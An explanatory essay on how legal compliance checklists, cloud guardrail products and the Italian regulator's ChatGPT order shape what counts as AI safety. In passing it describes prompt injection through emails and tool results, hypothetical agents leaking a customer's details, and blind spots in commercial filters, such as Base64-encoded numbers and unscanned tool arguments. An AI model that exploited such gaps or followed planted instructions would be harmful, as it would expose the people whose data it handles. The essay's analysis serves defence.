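# Compliance checklists as the working definition of AI safety

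## Legal categories, harm models and how a law becomes a checklist

Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) systems to other companies have to satisfy buyers that the systems are safe, and they often do so with a compliance checklist. Each item comes from a law, an industry standard or a contract, and can be marked as met or not met. For example, a checklist might require the vendor to mask personal data, protect health records, keep files in the agreed country and hold a security certificate. AI safety researchers usually use "safety" more broadly to mean keeping AI systems from hurting people, whether through a wrong answer, a misused tool or an accident nobody foresaw. How much the two meanings overlap varies from one law to the next.

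A legal category is a class of data, conduct or system that a law defines and attaches duties to, such as "personal data" or a "high-risk" AI system. Categories are all-or-nothing. In *Personal Data (Article 4(1) GDPR)*, the lawyer Thomas Helbing explains that the duties in European data protection law all apply if information has a link to an identifiable person, and none apply otherwise.

A harm model describes who could be hurt, by what sequence of events, how likely and how badly. Engineers derive safeguards from it. It treats harm as a matter of degree, whereas a legal category either applies or does not. Both legal categories and harm models lead to controls, which are technical or organisational safeguards that someone can check, such as a filter, an access rule or a review step. An attestation is a statement by an auditor or the company itself that specified controls exist or work.

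### One assistant, two lists

A phone company might have a customer-service assistant, built on a language model, that can read customer accounts and send emails. A compliance officer would start with the data the assistant handles and look up the duties that apply to it. A risk analyst would start with how people could be harmed. A stranger might talk the assistant into treating him as the account holder. An incoming email might contain hidden instructions to forward the account's contents elsewhere. The assistant might misstate a cancellation date and cost someone a year's fees, or send the same wrong email ten thousand times before anyone notices. Their lists might look like this.

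| Measure | From data law | From possible harms |
|---|---|---|
| Mask social security and card numbers in chats and logs | Yes | Yes |
| Limit which staff and systems can open accounts | Yes | Yes |
| Delete transcripts after a fixed period | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a privacy notice and sign data-handling contracts | Yes | No |
| Store transcripts in the agreed region | Yes | Rarely |
| Verify the customer's identity outside the chat | Partly | Yes |
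| Send emails only to addresses already on file | No | Yes |
| Cap emails and refunds per hour, with a stop switch | No | Yes |
| Test answers about fees and dates against the real terms | No | Yes |

The overlap is in the first three rows and partly includes identity checks. Suppose a violent former partner who knows the customer's date of birth gets the assistant to read out her new address. The chat still contains no social security number, and the company masks the transcript properly, stores it in the right region and deletes it on schedule.

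Data law does address this kind of danger. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to choose security measures that fit the risk and to assess the impact on people before any high-risk processing. An honest assessment would probably identify the former partner, but the checklist entry is likely to be "impact assessment completed", which is true whether or not the assessors considered her.

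### Four categories and their edges

Four terms recur on these lists, and none has a clean edge.

Personally identifiable information (PII) is the usual American term for data that identifies a person, but no single US statute defines it for every company. Several federal standards take their definition from Circular A-130 (2016), a White House rulebook for government agencies. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines PII as information that can distinguish or trace someone's identity, alone or combined with other data linkable to that person. A complaint about "the only vet in town" is a borderline case because it contains no name or number. In such cases, the federal guidance in *Personally Identifiable Information (PII)* requires an agency to assess the specific risk that someone could identify the person, rather than rely on a fixed list of data types.

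Personal data, the European term, is broader. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *What is personal data?*, quotes Article 4(1) of the GDPR, which defines it as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". This includes location data and online identifiers. In one borderline case, the Single Resolution Board, the EU body that winds up failing banks, collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular and passed some to the audit firm Deloitte with codes in place of names. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025), which concerned a parallel regulation for EU institutions, coded data need not be personal data for everyone who holds it. The Board still had to tell the commenters about the transfer, because that duty depends on whether the Board itself could identify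 them when it collected the comments.

Lawmakers are still negotiating the definition of personal data. The European Commission proposed changing it in the "Digital Omnibus", a package to simplify EU digital law. The EU's data protection authorities, EDPB and EDPS (2026), urged legislators to reject the change, warning that it would make the concept much narrower. In October 2026 the member states agreed to keep the existing definition in their negotiating position, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Under a narrower definition, some data could stop counting as personal while remaining just as dangerous to the people it describes.

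Protected health information (PHI) is a legal category under HIPAA, the US health privacy law of 1996, although The HIPAA Journal points out that the term does not appear in the original statute. Regulators defined it in section 160.103 of the HIPAA rules. It covers identifiable health information, in any medium, that health insurers, most care providers and their contractors hold. The exclusions NIST lists include employment records that a covered organisation holds as an employer. A nurse's diagnosis is therefore PHI in her hospital's patient files but not in its sick-leave file, though a leak from either would hurt her just as much.

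Data residency is a requirement or promise to store, and sometimes process, data in a given country or region. It has no single legal source. China's Cybersecurity Law requires operators of critical infrastructure to keep certain data in the country, the GDPR sets conditions on sending personal data out of the EU, and many residency promises exist only in contracts. If a contractor's engineer on another continent reads a file stored in Frankfurt, the vendor has kept a promise to store the file in the EU, but the remote access can still count as a transfer abroad under European rules.

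### A social security number on its way to a certificate

*Security in Numbers* (2008), a report by the US consumer protection agency, the FTC, gives the fullest account of how people are harmed through their social security numbers. The government created the number in 1936 to track workers' earnings. Businesses then adopted it as a general label for matching people to records, and many also treated it as a secret, accepting anyone who could recite it as its owner. It cannot serve both purposes well, because a label has to be widely shared, which makes it a poor secret. According to the FTC, the harm occurs when an impostor passes an identity check. In 2005 thieves opened new accounts in the names of 1.8 million consumers. The agency therefore prioritized better identity checks over hiding the numbers, because too many copies were already in circulation.

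Californian legislators had much of this story in front of them six years earlier. In the findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1386* (2002), the first US law to require companies to tell people about data breaches, they described thieves who open credit card accounts and buy cars in other people's names, working from sources as humble as magazine subscriptions and warranty registrations. The operative clause is much shorter. "Personal information" there means a name together with a social security number, a driver's licence or state identity card number, or a financial account number with its access code, when the name or the number is unencrypted. For the legislators' purpose, which was early warning, a short list made sense. What fell away was the lender who accepts a number as proof of identity. (A separate Californian law came closer to the harm. It restricted when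 businesses could require customers to use the number as identification, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Lockyer Alerts Consumers About Law to Help Prevent Identity Theft*.)

Another Californian statute requires "reasonable security" without defining the phrase. Kamala Harris, then the state's Attorney General, set a minimum standard in the California Department of Justice's *California Data Breach Report* (2016), which said that an organisation lacks reasonable security if it omits any applicable control from a list of twenty. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *Reasonable Security Becomes Reasonably Clear to the California Attorney General*, called this a striking effort to "regulate-by-report". Harris's office still addressed identity theft by urging companies to steer breach victims towards fraud alerts, which prompt a merchant to verify whoever is applying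 for credit. But it based its minimum standard on the twenty controls, which mostly protect the systems of the organisation holding the data.

The controls belong to the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit organisation. Federal agencies wrote the first version in 2008, and experts from government and industry have since revised it, drawing on real attacks. The standard is therefore based on a model of harm, but that model covers break-ins, which are only one early step towards identity theft. Control 13 includes software that watches outgoing traffic and can flag an email containing an unencrypted social security number, which is treated as one of several examples of sensitive data. In a mapping of Senate Bill 1386 to the Secure Controls Framework, a catalogue for matching laws with controls, the entry for "Social security number" reads "No applicable SCF control". It has no matching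 control because it is part of a definition and doesn't require anyone to do anything, but a mapping made this way includes the law's duties without the reasons for them.

Next, a buyer's purchasing staff send the vendor a questionnaire. Sometimes a whole sector shares one, such as EDUCAUSE's *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit*, which university technology leaders wrote for colleges. In a completed example posted by the software company Fullpath, the company answers yes when asked whether it has a written security programme and whether it assesses risks at least once a year. References to the Center's controls and four other standards follow several answers. The buyer learns that a risk assessment took place, but not what the assessors found.

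Then the vendor's product team builds something that makes it easy to answer "yes", which in an AI product is typically a filter that recognises the format of a Social Security number and masks it before the text reaches the model or the logs. The team decides which formats count and how sure the filter must be. The design doesn't depend on whether thieves already have the number, which they very often do. A breach at National Public Data, a background-check company, potentially exposed every American's number, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Massive data breach that includes Social Security numbers may be even worse* (2024). Trend Micro's *National Public Data Breach* (2024) put the count at 272 million distinct numbers. Masking is useful because it keeps the assistant from becoming another source of leaks, but it doesn't help the people whose numbers were in that breach. It also doesn't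 stop thieves from inventing a plausible number and building a new identity around it, a fraud the FTC had already described in 2008.

The last step is an audit, usually for a SOC 2 Type II attestation, in which an independent accountant reports on whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. Macktez, an IT consultancy, tells vendors that most large clients will accept a clean report in place of a questionnaire of 140 to 200 questions. If this one firm's impression is right, those buyers don't even see the individual answers. No one involved, from the legislators to the accountant, was responsible for finding out whether fewer people had accounts fraudulently opened in their names.

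### Law as the definition of safety

There is still a good case for starting from law. Anyone can read Senate Bill 1386, whereas outsiders usually can't see a vendor's own harm model. Customers injured by a violation can sue for damages. Buyers can compare two vendors' answers to the same questions. The legislature that wrote the list answers to voters and has since added medical information in 2008, online passwords in 2013 and licence-plate reader data in 2015. Most of the 46 states that followed California modelled their laws on its statute.

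The organisations that apply harm models also have their own interests. By 2016, 36 of the 47 states with breach laws generally let a company stay silent if it concluded that the breach posed no reasonable risk of harm. California and ten others required notice whenever an unauthorised person had acquired the data. California's rule is cruder but probably safer, because the company that lost the records does not judge the risk. Mandatory reporting also gave the California Department of Justice 657 breaches to study, which is evidence that a better harm model would need.

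The plainest objection is lag, since the law had been in force for about five years before it covered medical records. The 2002 text exempted encrypted data, while the version in force in January 2025, which FindLaw reproduces, also covers some breaches of encrypted data. A subtler problem is that checklists favour what an outsider can check. A tick can record that all staff completed the training, but finding out whether an impostor can talk his way past the assistant takes skilled testers, and the answer may change with the next model.

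Checklists can also reward evidence of effort over results, a pattern that scholars of "symbolic compliance" study in corporate policies and compliance offices. Before the Californian bill passed, the investment funds' trade body argued in *California Senate Bill 1386, June 2002* (Investment Company Institute, 2002) that it would "neither reduce nor prevent identity theft". The funds stood to bear some of the cost, which is a reason to trust their forecast less. But the FTC's later analysis gives it some support, since notifying a victim does not strengthen the lender's identity check. The FTC received 1,358,253 reports of identity theft in 2025, up 31% in a year, according to Experian's *U.S. Fraud and Identity Theft Losses Topped $15.8 Billion In 2025*. These reports are not a full count of victims, and nobody knows how many there would have been without breach laws. Still, the total is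 hard to reconcile with the idea that two decades of notices and masked numbers have solved the problem.

These objections are strongest where a law reaches the vendor only as a checklist, and they don't count against law in general. For example, the FTC recalled that when Congress limited cardholders' liability for disputed charges, a market in fraud-detection tools emerged. The limit gave the card industry a reason to work out for itself how fraud happens.

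Four questions help in judging any such list, whether it concerns cloud filters, health chatbots or the AI agent break-ins of 2026. Where did the list come from, and what was it first meant to do? What did vendors build to comply with it? Did harm fall, measured by victims, losses or incidents rather than controls passed? And what did the list leave out? Every list leaves something out, but an omission matters when people were hurt because of it, or plausibly could be, and buyers took the completed list as proof of safety.

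## Cloud guardrail products: what the filters look for

A vendor that needs to mask social security numbers can rent a guardrail instead of writing its own filter. A guardrail is a program that inspects what goes into or comes out of an AI model and blocks, masks or logs whatever matches a policy. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, Google Cloud sells Model Armor, and Microsoft sells Azure AI Content Safety, whose classifiers also power the guardrails in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. Each company publishes a list of what its product checks for. Readers can count the items on these lists to test whether commercial safety tools mostly encode legal categories, though the result depends on what counts as one item.

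### Counting checks, then counting data types

A workable rule is to count each named built-in check once, so a personal-data filter is one check however many kinds of number it recognises. Checks that the customer has to define, such as a list of forbidden topics, don't count. A check belongs in the legal row if a law defines what it detects, even if that is also plainly harmful, which biases the count towards the legal row. By these rules, the lists in AWS's *Create your guardrail*, Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* and Microsoft's overview of Foundry guardrails contain 29 checks.

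| What the check targets | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal category | Sensitive information (1) | Sensitive data; child sexual abuse material (2) | Personal data; copyrighted text; copyrighted code (3) | 6 |
| Content harm | Hate; insults; sexual; violence; misconduct; profanity (6) | Hate speech; harassment; sexually explicit; dangerous content (4) | Hate; sexual; violence; self-harm (4) | 14 |
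| Security attack | Prompt attacks (1) | Prompt injection and jailbreaks; malicious links (2) | User prompt attacks; indirect attacks; spotlighting (3) | 6 |
| Factual accuracy | Contextual grounding (1) | None | Groundedness (1) | 2 |
| Agent behaviour | None | None | Task adherence (1) | 1 |
| All built-in checks | 9 | 8 | 12 | 29 |
| Customer writes the rule (not counted) | Denied topics; custom words and patterns; automated reasoning | Custom topics | Custom categories | |

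A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. A prompt injection is a command planted in text that the model reads, such as an incoming email. Spotlighting is a Microsoft defence against prompt injection. Grounding checks compare an answer with the documents it should be based on. Task adherence checks compare an agent's next action with what the user asked for.

Six of the 29 checks, about a fifth, cover legal categories, while almost half cover offensive or dangerous content. The placement of hate speech is the most debatable, since some countries criminalise it, but most of what a hate filter flags is lawful in the United States. Moving all three hate checks into the legal row would still leave that row with under a third of the total. Amazon's own count of its product's features is similar, since AWS lists six safeguards and only the sensitive information filter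 covers a legal category.

The picture flips if every type of personal data counts separately. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* lists 31 built-in types. Google's basic setting has six, and Microsoft covers national identity numbers from more than 50 countries. Even if Microsoft's types numbered only 50, legal categories would account for 90 of 113 items, or four-fifths. (That is slightly generous, because a few of the types, such as cloud access keys and the code for a bank branch, don't identify a person.)

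The jump occurs because every country issues its own tax and health numbers, and each format needs an entry, whereas one classifier can cover insults in general. The count of checks therefore better reflects the range of things these companies worry about. The count of types is closer to what a compliance officer sees on the settings page, where the influence of law is obvious. Microsoft recommends its personal-data filter for meeting the requirements of HIPAA and California's consumer privacy law, the CCPA. SurePath AI, another guardrail vendor, goes further by letting administrators sort data types by legal or industry regime, with tags such as the GDPR, HIPAA and the payment card standard.

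The default settings give more priority to harmful content than to legally regulated data. Microsoft's customers generally need its approval to turn off the filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Its personal-data check is still a preview feature. Model Armor customers cannot turn off the filter for child sexual abuse material, but they can choose whether to scan for card numbers.

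The suspicion is right about only one component of the products. But the other 23 checks don't necessarily amount to a harm model. "Insults" and "violence" are kinds of text, much like the headings in a social network's moderation rules, and they don't specify who gets hurt or how. A violence filter can block a crime novelist's writing and let through a polite message that tells a stalker where someone now lives.

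### How a filter finds a number

Suppose a Canadian customer types "my SIN is 123-456-789 and I still can't log in". SIN stands for social insurance number, Canada's counterpart to the social security number. The digits are the sample in AWS's guide. A filter that uses every common technique would handle the message in five steps.

1. It searches for text of the right shape, in this case three groups of three digits. An order number can have the same shape.
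2. It runs a checksum, a sum that valid numbers satisfy. For a SIN this is the Luhn test: starting from the right, double every second digit, subtract nine from any result above nine, and add up all the digits. The total must be a multiple of ten. For 123-456-789 it is 47, so the number can't be a real SIN, and a strict filter would ignore it. Change the last digit to 2 and the total is 40, which passes. About one random number in ten passes by luck.
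3. A classifier, usually a small language model, weighs the surrounding words. "SIN" makes a match more likely, and "order number" makes it less likely.
4. The classifier produces a confidence score, and the filter acts only if the score clears a threshold.
5. The filter blocks the whole message, or masks the number by putting a label in its place.

Products combine these steps differently. AWS describes its built-in filter as probabilistic and dependent on context, and uses plain pattern matching for types that the customer defines. It mentions the Luhn test but does not say that the filter runs it. Databricks' *Detect sensitive data with a service policy* describes a deterministic detector, which always gives the same result for the same text. The programming interface in AWS's *InvokeGuardrailChecks* returns the type of each suspected identifier, its position in the text and a confidence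 score, and the developer decides what to do about it.

The American social security number has no check digit, so the second step can't help with it and the filter has to rely mostly on context. AWS advises customers not to submit single words or short phrases, because the classifier needs surrounding text, but in a chat, a person asked for their number will often type only the nine digits. Model Armor treats each message as a separate request and keeps no conversation history, so the question that would explain the digits is missing. It also doesn't decode text, so a card number in Base64, a standard way of rewriting data as letters and digits, passes undetected.

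A detector's performance is measured by its recall, the share of real identifiers that it finds, and its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. Lowering the threshold for an alarm usually raises recall but lowers precision. Suppose 100 messages out of 10,000 contain a social security number. A detector with 95% recall that wrongly flags 1% of the other messages will find 95 of the numbers, miss five and raise 99 false alarms. Its precision is then only 49%, even though it misclassifies only about 1% of all messages.

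AWS's and Microsoft's guides to their personal-data filters contain no precision or recall figures for any data type. Google Cloud describes the false-positive risk of Model Armor's confidence settings in words, from "very low" to "high". A buyer who reads "masks personal data: yes" on a questionnaire can't tell whether the filter misses one number in a hundred or one in five. A vendor could easily measure this by planting fake numbers in realistic conversations and counting how many the filter misses. Google Cloud advises customers to test their settings against known good and bad examples.

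Commercial pressure mostly pushes the threshold towards blocking less, because customers notice when a filter blocks a harmless message but not when it misses a number it should have caught. Google Cloud suggests starting its hate and harassment filters at "High", which sounds strict but flags only near-certain violations. Such labels can confuse even the people who write them. Microsoft's overview describes "Low" as the least restrictive setting for its content filters, but that setting blocks the most because it flags everything from low severity upwards.

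Amazon's filter can mask street addresses, which would prevent the last step, where the phone company's assistant reads a customer's new address to her violent former partner. But masking would also stop the customer from checking where her new phone is going. The filter has no information about who is asking, so the company must either withhold addresses from everyone or find another way to protect her, and it will probably turn address masking off.

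### Eighteen identifiers and one firefighter

HIPAA's Safe Harbor rule contains an older list of the same kind. A hospital may treat records as de-identified once it has removed 18 kinds of identifier and has no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. De-identified records are exempt from most of the law's privacy duties. The comparison is fair because vendors sell such filters as a route to HIPAA compliance, although AWS doesn't present its 31 types as a version of the rule.

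| Safe Harbor identifier | Built-in type in Amazon's filter |
|---|---|
| Names; phone numbers; fax numbers; email addresses; social security numbers; vehicle identifiers; web addresses; IP addresses | Yes (8) |
| Places smaller than a state; dates and ages over 89; account numbers; certificate and licence numbers; device identifiers; any other unique number, characteristic or code | In part (6) |
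| Medical record numbers; health plan numbers; biometric identifiers; full-face photographs | No (4) |

The partial matches would matter in a hospital. Amazon's filter doesn't treat a town on its own as an address, and it has no type for a date of birth or admission. It recognises the hardware address of a network device but has no type for the serial number of a pacemaker. Fingerprints and photographs fall outside it altogether because it reads only text. Record numbers are missing for a practical reason, since each American hospital chooses its own format and would have to supply its own pattern. (The list does include the national health numbers of Britain and Canada, which is no use to a clinic in Ohio.)

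Ten of the 31 types are specific to one country: five to the United States, three to the United Kingdom and two to Canada. A German company that wants to catch German tax numbers must write its own pattern. Germans are as vulnerable to tax fraud as Britons, so this part of the list presumably reflects where Amazon's customers are more than where people are at risk.

Amazon's list includes passwords, PINs, card security codes and cloud access keys, which HIPAA's list does not name. These do little to identify a person, and are presumably included because a thief can use them immediately to take money or enter a system. So even the part of the product that most resembles a law is based in small part on reasoning about harm.

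The list can't catch a sentence such as "Our only woman firefighter is back on light duties after her miscarriage." It contains no name, number, date, age or address, so it fits none of the 31 types, and it isn't hateful, sexual or violent either. Yet everyone in the town would know who she is. European regulators would almost certainly treat the sentence as health data about an identifiable person. If a hospital held it, it would very likely fail Safe Harbor too, either because the rule covers any unique "characteristic" or because the hospital would know that readers could identify her.

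The law protects the firefighter better than the software does, because engineers implemented the items that a program can recognise and left out the clauses that call for judgement. This criticism differs from the usual one about legalistic safety, and is perhaps more useful. A vendor could use a language model to judge whether a colleague or neighbour could work out who a message is about. That would cost more per message and produce more mistakes, but it would address the harm more directly and follow the statute more closely.

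### Where the email address gets through

Filters on prompts and replies suit a chatbot that only talks. An agent also calls tools, programs that look up records, send messages or change settings. Suppose an online shop runs an agent on Amazon's service with the filter set to mask email addresses, and a logged-in customer writes, "Please send me my invoice again."

The agent first calls a tool that fetches the customer's account. The result includes her address, maria@example.com, which the filter doesn't inspect because AWS excludes tool results. The model then writes the address into the arguments of a second tool call, which sends the invoice. AWS excludes those arguments too, and its own example is a model that passes a customer's email address to a tool that writes a file. The filter masks the address only in the agent's final reply to the customer, who already knows it: "I've sent your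 invoice to {EMAIL}."

Tool definitions, which tell a model what each tool does, are also exempt, so the model would still see a manager's address that a developer pasted into one. If the customer had typed her address into the chat, the filter would have masked it before it reached the model, but the invocation log, if the shop had turned it on, would still hold her original message. The filter's report of what it found would also contain the address, because it includes the matched text for the application to use. AWS points customers to a separate product for masking logs.

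There is a practical reason for all this, since an agent can't send an invoice to "{EMAIL}". But the same kind of tool call that sends Maria her invoice can also leak her address, if a hidden instruction makes the agent post her details to a stranger's server. The difference is the destination, and a filter that recognises the format of an email address has no information about that. The shop needs a rule such as "send invoices only to the address on file". The phone company's assistant got this kind of rule from the list of possible harms.

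AWS began to fill the gap in 2026 with several products. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) describes an interface that lets developers run individual checks at any point in an agent's work, including tool calls. The API doesn't block or redact anything, according to AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*, so the developer has to write the code that acts on the result. A day after announcing the API, AWS made the filters available at a gateway between an agent and its tools, as described in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). The filters can block sensitive data in both directions there, and the agent's own code can't skip them. On 29 November, AWS opened a limited trial of checks that evaluate a tool call in the context of the whole session, according to the news summary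 in AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds session-aware guardrails in gated preview* (2026). These checks can flag, for instance, a connection to a known malicious domain or a command that could expose passwords.

*AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the most ambitious of these additions, now in preview. Greenlight denies an agent every tool and network destination until the company allows it. A language model drafts detailed rules from the company's procedures and past tool calls, people approve them, and the service checks each call against them. Greenlight uses automated reasoning, a branch of mathematical logic that can prove whether a rule holds across a whole system without trying every case. This could express the furniture shop's invoice rule exactly. But the logic guarantees only that the agent obeys the rules, and it doesn't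 help with a rule that nobody thought to write. One early customer, the mortgage technology firm LoanLogics, wants to use Greenlight to check that its agents follow the thousands of policies that lenders receive from government agencies, investors and banks. That may well be sensible, and it would turn a tool for limiting what agents do into a very large compliance checklist.

Microsoft's guardrails can also scan tool calls and tool responses, a feature that is also in preview. Its task adherence check is the only one of the 29 that concerns what an agent does. In one of Microsoft's examples, a customer asks how much mobile data she has used this month and the agent prepares to change her data plan. The check flags the mismatch, and the application can block the call or ask a person. Microsoft's guided set-up is closer still to a harm model. Microsoft says the developer answers questions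 such as whether the agent can send emails or modify records, and the system recommends controls based on the answers.

Microsoft warns that its task adherence check may send data to US or EU regions outside the geography the customer chose. A company that has promised its clients to process transcripts in one country might therefore have to leave the check switched off. It would then meet the data residency requirement on its checklist by giving up the control most likely to stop its agent from doing something nobody asked for.

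### Should the filters follow the law more closely?

Some researchers think the products draw too little on law. In *Safety Compliance*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2025) argue that existing lists of unsafe content are ad hoc, and they propose the EU AI Act and the GDPR as the standard for AI safety instead. To test this, they trained a model to judge whether a situation complies with either law.

The researchers treated each law as a tree, with chapters branching into articles and clauses, and used every path from trunk to leaf as a seed. For each seed, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote one realistic scenario that the law prohibits and one that it permits. This produced 1,684 cases for the AI Act and 1,012 for the GDPR. The researchers split each set at random into equal halves for training and testing, and guessing would get half of the test cases right. They then trained Qwen3-8B, a small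 open model, on examples of DeepSeek's legal reasoning. In a final stage, the model wrote five answers to each case, and training made it more likely to produce answers that scored above the group's average. A correct verdict in the required format scored ten times as much as a wrong one in that format.

| Model | AI Act cases correct | GDPR cases correct |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues' trained model | 66.9% | 77.3% |
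| Qwen3-8B before training | 56.4% | 65.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 59.0% | 64.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, a Meta safety filter | 48.3% | 48.2% |

Training improved results by 10 to 12 percentage points, but a filter that misjudges a third of cases under the AI Act is nowhere near ready to block anything. The comparison models are also well behind those of late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of what a current model could do. DeepSeek's result is more troubling, because it wrote the scenarios yet disagreed with the intended verdict about four times in ten when it judged them. Perhaps it writes cases better than it judges them, or perhaps many of the cases are ambiguous. It is somewhat reassuring that three doctoral students in computational linguistics and law gave samples of the cases average marks above 95% for fit with the legal text. Even so, the trained model may partly have learned how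 DeepSeek writes a "prohibited" story. The reward in the final training stage also covered only the verdict and the format, so it didn't penalise a right answer that cited the wrong article.

Llama Guard, Meta's filter, sorts text into hazards such as violence and hate. A scenario about a company that skipped a required assessment can describe a violation of the law without using alarming words, so the filter has nothing to detect. Hu and colleagues count Llama Guard's chance-level score as a failure of the filter, but it could as easily be evidence that breaking these laws and producing dangerous text are largely separate matters.

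Their attempt to fit older safety data into the two laws supports the same conclusion. The trained model could not assign a chapter to between 16% and 20% of the examples in four existing safety datasets. Most of the examples it placed under the AI Act went into the chapters on penalties and on prohibited practices. The penalties chapter sets fines for companies and doesn't describe ways of hurting people, so the model seems to have put violent requests there for lack of a better fit. Large parts of both laws concern regulators, registers and procedures, and these parts are of little use for listing the ways a chatbot's answer could injure its reader.

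In *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, Burt, Maietta and Posniewski, who work on legal risk, compare commercial guardrails to content moderation on social media, which is cheap, fast and good at catching obvious offences. They argue that the filters miss the things that get companies sued, such as plausible but wrong medical advice, a leak of one user's information to another, or discrimination by a system that never uses an offensive word. Burt is chief executive of Luminos.AI and the other two work on "legal automation" there, so their employer stands to gain if readers decide they need legal testing as well as filters.

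The count of checks mostly supports their view, since 23 of the 29 aren't based on any law. They understate what the products can do in places, because grounding checks can catch some wrong advice and personal-data filters can catch some leaks. They are right about discrimination, which none of the 29 checks covers and a filter of this kind probably couldn't. If a lender's assistant encourages men to apply for larger loans than women with the same income, each reply on its own is polite, accurate and free of personal data. The unfairness shows up only when someone compares a few thousand replies, and these filters judge one exchange or one session at a time. That comparison would help both the women who are losing money and the lender's lawyers, so this is one of the cases where the same test suits a legal category and a harm model.

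## European data law: the Italian ChatGPT order and regional storage

In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, told OpenAI to change ChatGPT or keep it out of Italy. Cloud companies had chosen for themselves which parts of data law to turn into filters, but here the regulator made that choice for OpenAI.

The case began on 20 March 2023, when a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of strangers' conversations instead of their own. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), other users may also have seen the names, email addresses and last four payment card digits of subscribers, up to 440 of them in Italy. OpenAI traced the bug to an open-source library and fixed it the same day.

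Ten days later the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) summarises the order's four grounds. OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data. It had no legal basis for training its models on that data (the GDPR recognises six, including consent and the company's "legitimate interests"). ChatGPT sometimes made false statements about real people, although the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. ChatGPT also did not check users' ages, although OpenAI's terms set a minimum of 13. The leak had helped to prompt the investigation, but none of the four grounds concerned it.

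OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy, but users could get around the block. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) found that Italians' use of tools for bypassing internet restrictions rose significantly.

### The nine conditions

The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* set nine conditions for lifting the ban, seven of them due by the end of April. On 28 April OpenAI reported that it had met those seven. The privacy professionals' association IAPP reported in *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* that ChatGPT came back with a more visible privacy policy and a new opt-out form. Stricter age checks and a publicity campaign followed.

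| What OpenAI changed | Harm it reduced | Harm it left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy notice about training, linked before sign-up | Users typing in secrets without knowing that OpenAI may reuse them | Reuse of data from people who never visit the site |
| Forms to object to training | A later model learning, and perhaps repeating, someone's details | Whatever existing models had already learned |
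| Requests to correct or delete false statements | Repeated falsehoods about a person who complains | Falsehoods the person never hears of; wrong advice |
| "Legitimate interests" as the stated basis for training | None directly, though it gives people a right to object | Any harm from the training itself |
| Age gate asking for a date of birth | Use by under-13s who answer honestly | Children who lie; bad answers to teenagers |
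| Outside age checks, for users in Italy | Some of the lying | Bad answers to teenagers who pass |
| Newspaper interview and notices | Ignorance among those papers' readers | Ignorance among everyone else |

The correction requests probably helped individuals the most. OpenAI told the Garante that it corrects a false statement where it can, for instance by further training, and otherwise keeps the person's information out of ChatGPT's answers. Someone whom ChatGPT falsely calls a fraudster can therefore make it stop. But the duty of accuracy covers only personal data, so the Italian order did nothing about errors such as a wrong drug dose. A patient who follows that advice may be hurt much more badly than someone falsely accused of fraud.

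The age gate was weaker than it appeared. The Garante had asked OpenAI to keep out minors based on their declared age. OpenAI's version turned away users who said they were under 13 and admitted 13- to 17-year-olds who confirmed that a parent had agreed. OpenAI later hired Yoti, an age-checking company, which could estimate a user's age from a selfie with an error of 1.79 years. If that error is typical, a 12-year-old can easily pass for 13. The selfie check also intrudes on privacy. OpenAI limited the intrusion by having Yoti delete the photo at once and pass on only a session number and a result. The Garante had said it was worried that children would receive answers unsuited to their age, but none of these measures changed what ChatGPT told a 15-year-old who got in.

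OpenAI told the Garante that it had let users object to training since ChatGPT's launch, and that it had put up an online form for this in February 2023, before the ban. *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), a Cross-Border Data Forum commentary on the case, therefore goes too far in claiming that none of the changes would have happened without the order. But users had trouble finding such options, and people who had never used ChatGPT had been told nothing. The order extended the right to object to them and put the notice where new users would see it before signing up. This was a modest change to the product, but it took a month, which is very fast for regulation.

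### A fine and a question of jurisdiction

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.6% of its 2023 turnover. Of this, €9 million was for failing to show a legal basis for training, failing to inform people and failing to check ages. Another €5.68 million was for the publicity campaign. The Garante had wanted notices on radio, television, in newspapers and online, with the wording agreed in advance. OpenAI gave one newspaper interview and bought space in two papers without asking first. The remaining €320,000 was for not reporting the March leak to the Garante. (OpenAI had reported it to the Irish authority within three days, assuming that the Irish would pass it on.)

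The penalty for poor publicity was almost eighteen times the penalty for the unreported leak. There is a case for this difference. The leak affected at most a few hundred Italians and OpenAI fixed it quickly, whereas training had potentially used data about anyone in Italy who had ever appeared on the web, and publicity was the only way to inform those who didn't use ChatGPT.

The finding on legal basis is harder to connect with harm. OpenAI produced an impact assessment first drafted in February 2023 and an undated analysis of its legitimate interests. Neither document proved that OpenAI had settled on a legal basis before it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and the Garante treated this lack of proof as the violation. A memo dated October 2022 would have largely answered the charge without any change to the training. The Garante did not decide whether legitimate interests could in fact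 justify the training, or rule on the charge about false statements. It sent both questions, which were the closest to what ChatGPT did to people, to the Irish authority.

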